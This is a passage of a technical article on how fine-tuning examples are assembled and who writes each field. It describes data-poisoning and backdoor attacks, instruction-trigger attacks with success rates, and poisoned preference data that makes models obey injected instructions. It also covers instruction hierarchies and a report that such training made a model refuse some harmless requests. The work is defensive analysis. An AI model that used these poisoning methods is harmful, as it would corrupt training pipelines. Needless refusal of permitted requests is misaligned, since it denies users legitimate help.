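# Trust boundaries between instructions and data in model fine-tuning pipelines

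## How a fine-tuning example is made and who writes each part

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a very large body of general text. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions or does a narrow job well. It needs far less data than the first round of training (often a few thousand examples, sometimes close to a million), and much of that data can come from people outside the developer's staff, such as customers, hired labellers, volunteers and people who posted reviews on a shop's website. A trust boundary is the line in a fine-tuning pipeline beyond which the developer no longer accepts content without a check. To decide where to draw it, the developer needs to know what an example contains and who wrote each part.

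A fine-tuning example consists of fields. The instruction tells the model what to do, and the input text is what the instruction applies to. Together they form the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers. The response is the answer that the model learns to give, or that somebody judges during training. A label is a judgement on the example, such as a class, a preference between two responses, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some examples also include a reference answer, a known correct result that software can compare with the model's answer.

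Suppose a shop wants a model to sort its product reviews. The instruction reads "Say whether this review is positive or negative." The input text is a review: "The kettle boils fast, but the lid snapped in the first week." The response is "Negative." The other fields the example needs depend on the kind of training.

### What each stage of training uses

Most recipes start with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the instruction, the input text and the response. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the dataset's response to the prompt more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Whether the model also learns to produce the prompt is a design choice. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) train models to produce both the instruction and the response in their main experiments, and only the response in a secondary one. In the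 first setting, the model learns to write any instruction that an outsider supplied.

Reward modelling trains a second model to predict human judgements. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed labellers between four and nine responses to one prompt and had them rank the lot. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so between 6 and 36, and on each pair training reduces

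$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the response that the labeller preferred, y_l the other response, r the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose response A to the kettle prompt is "Negative" and scores 1.2, while response B is "Positive" and scores −0.3. The gap is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is about 82%. If the labeller did pick A, training widens the gap; if the labeller picked B, training narrows it. This stage uses the prompt, both responses and a preference label.

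Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to raise that score. The dataset supplies only the instruction and the input text, and the model writes its own response. The reward model scores the response, and proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, though Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set theirs so low (a weight of 0.001) that they thought it might be unnecessary. The labellers' judgements still affect the model, but only through the reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that a hostile annotator can choose the prompts for this stage but not the responses. Reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning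 is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same data as reward modelling but drops the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a mapping between reward functions and language models that makes it possible to train the language model directly on the preference pairs with a simple cross-entropy loss. A scaled log ratio, log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), replaces the score r. It measures how much more probable the response is under the model in training than under a fixed reference model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF uses the preferences to train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy (the language model that gives the answers), while DPO uses them to train the policy directly.

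Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs even less. *KTO* (2024) describes it as learning from a binary signal, desirable or undesirable. For the kettle prompt, a single record could hold the response "Positive" and a thumbs-down, with no second response to compare. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as comparing the log ratio r with a reference point z₀, then valuing a desirable response at λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) and an undesirable one at λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)). The two λ weights let a developer give thumbs-down records more weight than thumbs-up records, or the reverse.

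In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the last stage of their open training pipeline reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this stage, a verifier, which is a program that scores a response by a rule, replaces the reward model. It might compare a mathematical result with a reference answer or run code in a sandbox. Somebody has to supply the verifier, so it is also a possible point of attack. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a common way to train on the verifier's scores. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer is weighted by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of four attempts at the kettle review say "Negative" and match the reference answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The three matching answers then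 get +0.58 each and the other gets −1.73.

For the kettle review, the fields look like this:

| Stage | Instruction and input text | Response | Label or reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | from the dataset | "Negative", from the dataset | none |
| Reward modelling | from the dataset | "Negative" and "Positive", from the dataset | preference label: "Negative" is better |
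| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | from the dataset | the model's own, during training | none; the reward model gives a score |
| DPO | from the dataset | "Negative" and "Positive", from the dataset | preference label: "Negative" is better |
| KTO | from the dataset | "Positive" alone, from the dataset | thumbs-down |
| RLVR | from the dataset | the model's own, during training | reference answer: "Negative" |

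The word "Negative" is a response in one row and a reference answer in another. It may well have started as a class label in an old research dataset.

### Who wrote the fields in documented pipelines

A template turns an old class label into a response. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes a shared library of templates, which it calls "prompts". Each template has fixed wording with slots for the columns of a dataset, and software applies it to every example. The finished kettle example therefore has three authors, who may never have met. A template writer wrote the instruction, a shopper wrote the review, and whoever judged the review decided the verdict given in the response, although the template writer chose its wording. By January 2022 the library held 2,052 English templates for 170 datasets, gathered through an open hackathon in which almost 50 people from more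 than 25 institutions had taken part. Other contributors reviewed each template before it was added.

FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks with instructions added, relies on outside datasets in much the same way. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) describe it as a combination of many open datasets and say the later FLAN-PaLM model was trained on more than a thousand. They also mention Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection whose organisers encourage submissions from anyone.

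InstructGPT drew on two groups of contributors, a contributor being anyone outside the developer's trusted staff whose text or judgement enters the training data. One group was a team of about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test. They wrote the responses for supervised fine-tuning and ranked model outputs for the reward model. The other group was OpenAI's customers, who typed prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a recurring notice told them that their data might go into training. Ouyang and colleagues left out data from customers who used the models in production. Their count of training prompts by author shows the mix changing from stage to stage (the shares are simple arithmetic on their figures):

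| Training set | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Customer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward modelling | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

By the last stage, every prompt came from a customer and the model wrote every response. OpenAI capped each user at 200 prompts, dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and filtered out personal information.

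The labellers wrote less text than the count of 11,295 supervised prompts suggests. In one format, a labeller wrote an instruction (asking for the sentiment of a tweet, for instance), several tweets and the answers. The researchers turned K pairs of tweets and answers into K training examples, each with the other pairs as demonstrations in the prompt. One contractor thus wrote the instruction, the input text and the response, and the same wording entered the training set repeatedly. In another format, labellers wrote prompts to fit use cases that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Those applicants influenced the prompts without writing them, so provenance, the record of who wrote a field and who could have changed or steered it, has to include them.

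Anthropic's 2022 helpful-and-harmless data came from crowd workers, about 80% of it through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and much of the rest through Upwork. At each turn of a conversation, a worker wrote a message and then chose between two model responses, so one person supplied both the prompt and the label. Bai and colleagues spot-checked workers' writing instead of filtering workers by the quality of their choices, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They later found that workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. The meaning of a label also depended on the task, since workers picked the better response for helpfulness but the *more harmful* one for harmlessness.

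The main dataset contained roughly 140,000 comparisons. For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues reused 137,000 prompts from it and added 369,000 generated by a language model. The generated prompts made up 73% of the total, and the model wrote them with about ten good human queries in its context as examples.

Two records in a conversation dataset can look identical but have different possible authors. Furukawa and Oprea distinguish direct submission, where a contributor hands over a finished transcript or example, from hosted interaction, where the developer runs a chatbot and keeps the logs. A contributor who submits a transcript can invent both the instruction and the response, while one who types into a hosted chatbot controls the prompt, but the chatbot writes the response. ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users posted online and the source of the Vicuna model's training data,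 is an example of direct submission. WildChat, which holds logs of real users talking to a chatbot, is an example of hosted interaction.

OpenAssistant is harder to classify from second-hand descriptions. Furukawa and Oprea list it with the hosted chatbots, while Lambert and colleagues describe it as the work of volunteers. These descriptions could imply different writers for the response field, so anyone assessing what a hostile contributor could have written would need to find out which is right.

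One model can be trained on data from all these sources. Of the 939,344 prompts in Tülu 3's supervised mix, 100,000 came from WildChat, 89,982 from the second version of FLAN and 7,132 from OpenAssistant. Another 284,919, about 30%, were synthetic problems in mathematics, coding and instruction-following. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these from short descriptions of imaginary people, taken from a collection called Persona Hub. GPT-4o also wrote the mathematical solutions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

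Many public datasets combine other datasets, so Lambert and colleagues had to trace the subsets by hand. They excluded ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to model training, or even to the data's release. They also removed the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback and did not use HelpSteer2 because its prompts drew on ShareGPT. They did this for licensing reasons, and a licence establishes that a developer may use a text but not who could have tampered with it.

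The pipelines described above are all ones whose builders chose to publish details. Lambert and colleagues noted that on 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had released its post-training data. Without the data, outsiders could not tell how much came from user conversations, labelling firms or training tasks the developer had bought. InstructGPT's proportions are the most detailed given here, but they describe a model from 2022 and are weak evidence about what goes into a commercial model in 2026.

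### Poisoning and how to measure it

Poisoning means putting chosen examples or labels into training data to change what the model learns. Wan and colleagues describe an attacker who submits data as an ordinary user would. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker makes the response or label wrong, for instance by marking the kettle review "Positive". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the prompt and leaves the response or label correct, so checking the answers reveals no errors.

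A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger is often a word or phrase, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also find themes and cross-lingual cues used as triggers in the research literature. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern instead of a fixed string. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the backdoor.

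Poisoning does not have to plant a backdoor. Li and colleagues use a separate category for changes that loosen or distort a model's safety behaviour without a trigger. Furukawa and Oprea study poisoning meant to make a model leak other contributors' instructions.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls, so interpreting it requires knowing which set of examples is the denominator. Furukawa and Oprea add 100 poisoned records to 5,040 ordinary ones, which makes the rate about 1.9% of the fine-tuning set. In a mix the size of Tülu 3's, the same 100 records would be about 0.01%. If all 100 belong to a review-sorting task with 500 examples, they make up 20% of that task.

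Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label negative reviews as positive whenever the trigger appears. A tester adds the trigger to 200 negative reviews and finds that the model labels 150 of them positive, for an attack success rate of 75%. Running the same 200 reviews without the trigger shows how many the model mislabels anyway. If it labels 10 of them positive, the baseline is 5%, and the trigger has added 70 percentage points.

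## What it means to trust an instruction and distrust data

Programmers learn early to keep instructions separate from data. If a database runs whatever customers type as a command, an attacker can type a command, so careful software never runs typed text that way. When a fine-tuning example contains a developer's question about a stranger's review, the same approach would be to trust the question and check the review. Whether this policy is sound depends on whether "instruction" refers to what a piece of text does, how much weight a model should give it, or who wrote it.

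### Role, authority and provenance

A field's role is the job it does in the prompt. "Say whether this review is positive or negative" has the role of an instruction, and the review has the role of input text. Authority is the weight that a deployed model should give to a piece of text when it conflicts with another. The wording usually shows the role, and the developer's policy sets the authority, but provenance (who wrote or influenced the text) is a matter of history, and two identical strings can have different histories. (Many papers use "role" for a message's type, such as system or user, which is really a matter of authority.)

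Knowing whether a piece of text is an instruction or data doesn't establish where it came from. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) reports an experiment that illustrates this. The researchers fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, to classify film reviews. Each prompt held a review followed by a question about its sentiment. For 5% of the positive training reviews (181 of them), they inserted a short neutral phrase between the review and the question. The phrase could be read as the end of the review or the start of the question, and the paper describes such phrases both as part of the text and as innocuous instructions. Under either reading, the phrase led the model to call 99% of negative test reviews positive, compared with 10% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. A developer who wants to prevent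 this has to ask who could have put a phrase in that position, regardless of whether it counts as an instruction or data.

Role and authority differ whenever input text contains a command. Suppose the kettle review ends with "Tell your friends to buy a different one." That sentence is grammatically an instruction, but a model that sorts reviews should not act on it. Under the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, models should by default treat commands inside quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information (quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). But a model that ignored every such command would be less useful. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web page with a link that reads "Click here" for a basketball score. If the user asked for the score, the model may follow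 the link, because the words fit the user's request.

Authority and provenance are harder to distinguish because they tend to match in products, where the developer writes the top-level message and the customer writes the one below. They need not match in training data. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) describes a dataset of 43,380 examples built from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. GPT-5-mini wrote compatible and contradictory variants, and the valid instructions were then assigned to authority levels at random. Two sentences by the same model can therefore be at opposite ends of the hierarchy. The mismatch also occurs in products. Wallace and colleagues advise developers of summarising tools to put the task in the system message and the third party's text in the user message, which gives a stranger's review the user's level of authority.

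Giving text the wrong trust level can do harm because models learn to act on the tags that mark the level. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), even training data not designed to teach this does so, because models in ordinary chat logs almost always obey the system message. Text inside a privileged tag then gains influence regardless of who wrote it.

### Three ways to divide the work

Raghuram and colleagues describe three ways for a developer to share the writing of examples with crowd workers. Each gives a hostile worker access to different fields:

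| Workers supply | The developer supplies | What a hostile worker can poison |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Input text and responses | The instruction, leaving the response correct (clean-label) |
| Input text and responses | A fixed instruction | The input text, the response or both (clean-label or dirty-label) |
| Responses only | The instruction and input text | The response (dirty-label only) |

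Trusting instructions and inspecting data works when the instruction is fixed. It fails badly when workers write the instructions, because the only field they can change goes uninspected. Where workers supply only responses, a hostile worker cannot insert a phrase into the prompts but can still choose which prompts to answer wrongly. That may be enough for a backdoor, since *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists a method that works by changing labels alone.

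Their survey sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the label, the input or both. For language models, the input in this scheme is the whole prompt, so a worker who tampers with the question and a shopper who tampers with the review fall into the same category. But a developer would need to screen different people in each case.

The table also depends on the order of work. A worker who adds an instruction to a finished example cannot change its response. If someone else, or a model, answers the instruction afterwards, the worker can steer the response without writing it. The phrase "the developer supplies" is also loose, because a shop that hands its workers old customer reviews has supplied the input text but did not write it. A developer who outsources the whole collection, a case Raghuram and colleagues also mention, may receive a dataset in which the vendor could have written any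 field.

### The argument for trusting instructions

Set out in full, the case for leaving instructions unchecked runs as follows:

1. The developer wrote the instructions.
2. Nobody else could alter or steer them.
3. Harm requires text that the attacker wrote.
4. Therefore, only the data and the labels need checking.

The first premise holds for a shop whose staff write one question and use it for every review, but not for PromptSource's volunteer-written templates or for InstructGPT's reward modelling, where most prompts came from customers. A developer who downloads a combined dataset can wrongly assume the premise holds, because a finished example does not show who wrote its template.

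The second premise is stricter and can fail even when trusted people wrote every word, as it did for the InstructGPT prompts that labellers based on applicants' use cases. Text can also change after someone writes it. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software-security foundation, lists places where an attacker might alter training data, including in storage, on the way to storage and at the supplier. For the data and settings that shape an agent's behaviour, OWASP recommends version control, restricted access, and separate people to write, review and deploy. The premise is reasonable for text under that kind of control, provided that its writers did not work from an outsider's material. A single fixed question can easily meet that standard, but Tülu 3's supervised mix could not, because it drew on many public and synthetic sources.

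The third premise is false for any pipeline that collects outside judgements, because a thumbs-down or a choice between two model-written responses changes what the model learns without adding any text. The premise can also fail for written answers. If a hostile worker gives wrong answers only where the developer's instruction uses a certain wording, the model may learn to connect that wording with the wrong answer, even though the developer chose the wording. The premise can hold only where outsiders supply text but no ratings, and have no say over which records the developer keeps.

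If all three premises hold, the developer may skip checking the instruction, but it would be a mistake to check the remaining fields one at a time. In the film-review experiment, a neutral phrase and a correct answer each look fine alone. The attack consists of pairing the phrase only with positive answers.

### Instructions and input text in the loss

Could training itself teach the model to treat the two parts of the prompt differently? The supervised loss gives no reason to expect it. Write s for the instruction, x for the input text and r₁, …, r_T for the tokens of the response. Training reduces

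$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid s, x, r_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and r_{<t} for the response tokens before position t. Each term measures how improbable the model finds the correct next token, given everything to the right of the bar. The instruction and the input text both stand there, as the same kind of conditioning. No term gives the instruction a protected status or limits what the model may learn from the input text.

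In practice the two are often a single string. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, define a prompt as the instruction joined to the data, with ⊕ for joining strings. In the film-review experiment, the review x comes first, the phrase z next and the question s last, and

$$(x \oplus z) \oplus s = x \oplus (z \oplus s)$$

The phrase belongs to the review on the left and to the question on the right. The tokens are the same in both, so the loss and the weight update are also the same.

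A toy model shows how the inserted phrase gains influence. Let the probability of "Positive" be σ(a + b), where a is the weight on the words "boils fast" and b is the weight on the phrase. Both weights start at 0, so the initial probability is 0.5. For a training example that contains both features and has the correct answer "Positive", the loss −log σ(a + b) has a slope of −0.5 in both a and b, so one gradient step of size 1 raises each weight to 0.5. The next prompt with both features gets a probability of σ(1), about 0.73. A prompt with only the phrase gets σ(0.5), about 0.62, although the phrase has nothing to do with kettles. If the phrase never appears with a negative answer, no example lowers b. Real language models are far more complicated, but Raghuram and colleagues explain clean-label attacks similarly, as a strong correlation between the trigger and the response.

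Developers can put special tokens between the instruction and the input text, so the two versions of the string are no longer identical. These markers give the model something to learn from, but they are still part of the conditioning, and the model has to learn their meaning from examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses prompts with five priority levels. Its method needs about 10,000 training examples to teach the model the new markers and about 8,700 more to teach it to obey the order of the levels.

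Another common design choice, leaving the prompt tokens out of the loss, can look like a boundary. If q₁, …, q_M are the tokens of the whole prompt, training on everything reduces

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(q_j \mid q_{<j}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

Leaving the prompt tokens out of the loss removes the first sum, so the model is no longer trained to generate prompts. That matters for the leaks that Furukawa and Oprea study. The second sum remains, with each term still conditioned on the whole prompt q, so the model still learns which responses follow which prompts. In FLAN-T5, for example, an encoder reads the prompt and a decoder writes the response, and ordinary fine-tuning applies the loss only to the response. The phrase still produced a 99% attack success rate. Raghuram and colleagues were not testing this design choice, so their result shows that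 it does not prevent an attack, but not how much it might weaken one.

### The boundary at deployment

The loss does not distinguish instructions from data, so developers who want a finished product to do so have to teach it through examples. The usual starting point is OpenAI's 2024 work, in which Wallace and colleagues compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. They proposed an instruction hierarchy in which system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool outputs such as search results.

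"The Instruction Hierarchy" handles lower-level instructions differently depending on whether they fit the higher-level ones. For those that fit, it splits a single request (a 20-line poem in Spanish) into pieces, places them at different levels, and trains the model to give the response to the full request. For those that don't fit, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen them. It assumes that any instruction found while browsing belongs to the second group. The paper reports that after this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo defended its system message against extraction 63% better and resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get past safety training) over 30% better, although the training data included no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

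OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule formally. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and go down the levels from system to tool. Each level's instructions allow a set Cᵢ of responses, and

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

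Suppose the developer asks for fewer than 50 words and the user asks for Spanish. The model should write a short answer in Spanish. If a web page contains an instruction to write 500 words, no response can satisfy all three, so the model ignores the page. But if the page contains an instruction to mention a certain brand of kettle, a short Spanish answer can easily include it. The rule as written only settles conflicts between levels, so it would allow this instruction. The 2025 version of the Model Spec deals with this case separately. As *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises it, the model ignores untrusted data by default.

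Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks that pair a higher-priority instruction with a conflicting lower-priority message. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them after testing them on the model being trained, and a Python program graded the responses. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The model became slightly worse at chat, with its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model falling from 71% to 66%.

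*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses RLVR to train models to reason, before answering, about how system and user instructions relate. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's and NVIDIA's training sets had no examples of conflicts between two goals, as opposed to conflicts that involve a constraint. Adding such examples improved the models' adherence to the hierarchy. This gap, in October 2026, suggests that the boundary a model learns is still only as complete as its training data.

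The instruction hierarchy therefore serves a different purpose from a trust boundary in the pipeline. It defines which text in a prompt a trained model should follow, but it does not limit what a model learns from a training record, whatever tags the record carries. The model also learns the hierarchy itself from training records, so bad records can weaken it.

### Poisoned alignment data and prompt injection

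In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model will process, so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's. Most research on the subject treats the model as fixed and varies the hidden text. Shao and colleagues poisoned the training data first, to see whether later injections would work better.

The attacker adds whole records to the data for supervised fine-tuning or preference training. In a poisoned record, the prompt contains a second task inside the first, and the response, or the preferred response, completes the second. Training on these records has the opposite effect to training on an instruction hierarchy, because it makes the model more likely to follow injected instructions. It does this without planting a fixed trigger, and the effect extends to injection styles that the poisoned records did not use.

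For each experiment, Shao and colleagues drew 1,000 ordinary records from one of two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data) and ORCA-DPO, and added poisoned records equal to 10% of that number. The attacker thus controlled 100 of 1,100 records, or about 9% of the final set. They then tested all 49 pairings of seven language tasks, with one task as the user's and one as the attacker's. In their stricter measure, an injection counts only if the model completes the attacker's task correctly and does not do the user's. The average scores with ORCA-DPO, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

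| Model | Training | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | DPO | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-7b-it | DPO | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | DPO | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | DPO | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Standard tests would probably miss the change. Llama-3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 63.4% after clean training and 63.6% after poisoned training, while its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76.6% to 75.3%. Poisoning also did the most harm to the two models that followed instructions best, Llama-3 and Gemma, and Shao and colleagues suggest that the two findings are related.

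Shao and colleagues compared their method with an earlier attack that flips the labels on existing preference pairs. With HH-RLHF, flipping raised Llama-3's score by only 0.01, while the full method raised it by 0.27. For this aim, the attacker seems to need some control over the prompt as well as the judgement. The researchers say an attacker could get that control by publishing a dataset that a developer might download, working as a crowd worker, or typing prompts into a chatbot that collects feedback.

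It is unclear how worrying this is. The clean models were already easy to hijack, and reaching 10% would take about 94,000 records in a training mix the size of Tülu 3's, though only 100 for a firm that fine-tunes on a thousand examples. The tests also joined the instruction and the text into one string, so they are weak evidence about products that put outside text in a separate tool message. They were done before IH-Challenge, so they don't show whether training of that kind would undo the damage.

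### A rule from computer security

Military computer security in the 1970s was mostly about secrecy, and its formal models controlled who could read information. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by Kenneth Biba for the US Air Force, addressed the neglected question of who could change it. Biba was particularly concerned with indirect threats, in which an attacker never touches the target but supplies something it will use, and he gave the example of poisoning somebody's food.

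One of his proposals, an audit policy, tracks how far low-quality information has spread. Every subject (an active party, such as a program) and every object (something passive, such as a file) has a level c, where a higher number means more trust. When subject s reads object o, the subject's level changes, and when it modifies o, the object's level changes:

$$c'(s) = \min\big(c(s),\, c(o)\big) \qquad\qquad c'(o) = \min\big(c(s),\, c(o)\big)$$

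Content in a fine-tuning pipeline is only as trustworthy as the least trusted party who could have influenced it.

If the developer's staff have a level of 3, screened contractors 2 and the public 1, then a question that staff wrote from scratch stays at 3 and a shopper's review is at 1. When an InstructGPT contractor read an applicant's description and wrote a prompt to match, the contractor's level fell from 2 to 1, and the prompt was also at 1. A response that a model writes after reading the review is at 1 too, however carefully the developer built the model. The formula does not include role or authority, and the level depends on whether someone could have tampered with the text, even if no one did.

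Biba proved a related result for a policy that enforces the levels instead of just recording them. Under that policy, if information can pass from one object to another through any chain of readers and writers, the second object's level cannot be higher than the first's. An outsider's template does not become more trustworthy by passing through a public library, a combined dataset and a vendor.

Biba saw that under this rule levels can fall but never rise, so after enough reading and writing everything may end up at the bottom. A training run reads every record in its mix, so almost any model that learned from public text would be at level 1, and the rule would not distinguish a carefully built model from a carelessly built one. The rule is more useful for individual fields before training starts. The MITRE report also describes a looser policy that lets a program read anything but makes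 it responsible for validating what it reads. A developer who follows that approach can accept a low-level record after a check, and the record then deserves as much trust as the check.

Both approaches rely on someone having assigned the levels correctly. OWASP warns that provenance records can be false or incomplete, and recommends treating components of AI agents as untrusted if nobody can verify where they came from. The same default for training data would put a field with no known author at level 1, even if it reads like an instruction from the developer.

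## When crowd workers write the instructions

The first premise of the case for trusting instructions is false when crowd workers or volunteers write them. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma et al., 2023) tested how much damage a hostile contributor could do by changing only the instructions.

### An attack that leaves texts and answers alone

The researchers used four public classification datasets: film reviews (positive or negative), forum posts (hateful or not), tweets (four emotions) and questions (six types). The attacker replaces the instructions in about 1% of the training examples, choosing only examples that already have the answer the attacker wants from the model. The input texts and their correct answers stay the same. The replacement instruction then serves as the trigger, and the researchers measure the attack success rate on test examples with a different correct answer.

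ChatGPT wrote the most successful replacements, which were fluent and suited the task. The original instructions came from PromptSource. FLAN-T5 had already trained on FLAN's own instructions, and Xu and colleagues wanted to imitate a developer who collects new ones from a crowd. For comparison, they ran five attacks that changed only the input text and also left the answers correct. These are the FLAN-T5 results for the attack of each type with the highest average:

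| Dataset | Examples poisoned | Attack success, input text changed | Attack success, instruction changed | Clean accuracy, before and after the instruction attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69 | 53.8% | 99.3% | 95.6%, 95.6% |
| Forum posts | 77 | 71.0% | 94.5% | 92.1%, 92.3% |
| Tweets | 32 | 45.5% | 88.5% | 84.5%, 85.1% |
| Questions | 49 | 13.6% | 99.1% | 97.2%, 97.0% |
| Average | | 46.0% | 95.4% | |

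Clean accuracy, the accuracy on test examples without the trigger, barely changed. The attack also worked on GPT-2 and LLaMA2. On the largest LLaMA2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, it succeeded on 96.5% of film reviews, 83.3% of forum posts and 84.4% of tweets.

The 46.0% figure somewhat understates what an attacker could do with input text, because the attack with the best average did badly on the questions, where a different attack reached 58.7%. Choosing the best input-text attack for each dataset gives an average of 57.3%, still far below 95.4%.

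### Comparing like with like

The two attacks in that table differ in more than the field they change, since they also make different kinds of changes. Xu and colleagues tried several similar changes in both places, which makes for a fairer comparison. Averaged over the four datasets, the attack success rates were:

| Change | In the input text | In the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a rare word | 17% | 23% |
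| Insert a fixed sentence | 21% | 36% |
| Replace the whole instruction with that sentence | n/a | 66% |
| Rewrite in an unusual style | 17% | 88% |
| Rewrite with an unusual sentence structure | 46% | 86% |

Inserting a single word in the instruction rather than the input text makes little difference. The inserted sentence did better on average in the instruction, but only because of large gains on film reviews and forum posts; on tweets and questions it did slightly worse. Xu and colleagues write that all their variants of the instruction attack consistently beat attacks on input text, but in their own results, swapping one word of the instruction for a synonym averaged 12%, worse than any of the five input-text attacks.

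The attack works when it replaces or rewrites the whole instruction, but even then, comparing it with rewriting the reviews isn't quite fair. Rewriting 69 reviews in an odd style produces 69 different texts, and the model has to learn what they share, whereas rewriting the instruction in that style repeats the same string 69 times.

### Why an instruction might have more influence

The attack works partly because the instruction is repeated. In the earlier toy model, the probability of "Positive" was σ(a + b). Suppose b is now the weight on the replacement instruction. The weights again start at 0, and training takes one step of size 0.1 on each of the 69 poisoned reviews, which are all positive. Each step raises both weights by 0.1 × (1 − σ(a + b)). The words of any one review gain at most 0.05 because that review appears only once, but the instruction appears with every review, so b rises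 to about 1.8. For a new negative review whose own words have a weight of −1, the replacement instruction raises the probability of "Positive" from 27% to 69%.

The same arithmetic applies to a fixed sentence that an attacker inserts into 69 reviews, so repetition can't explain why that sentence achieved only 21% in the input text but 66% as a replacement instruction. A second possible explanation is that replacing the instruction also removes the original question. The model learns from thousands of ordinary examples to answer that question by reading the review, and while the question is still there, it can keep doing so instead of responding to the attacker's sentence. This explanation fits two other results. Replacing the instruction with a sentence unrelated to the task averaged 80%, and synonyms failed, which Xu and colleagues suspect was because the altered instruction was too similar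 to the original. They did not test the effect of removing the question separately from the other effects.

Their explanation is that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to input texts, but this is a conjecture because they measured attack success, not attention.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared how models distribute attention over a sentence with and without an instruction attached. Adding the instruction changed the pattern in LLaMA and in Alpaca and Vicuna, two models made by tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. In the deeper layers, the change shrank in LLaMA but grew in the tuned models, and a noise prefix did not have this effect. Tuning therefore seems to make models more sensitive to instructions, but this doesn't show that they attend to the instruction more than to the input text.

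*Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following* (2023) measured something closer to what the conjecture claims. For the first token of the model's answer, it calculated

$$\frac{\text{average attention to each instruction token}}{\text{average attention to each input token}}$$

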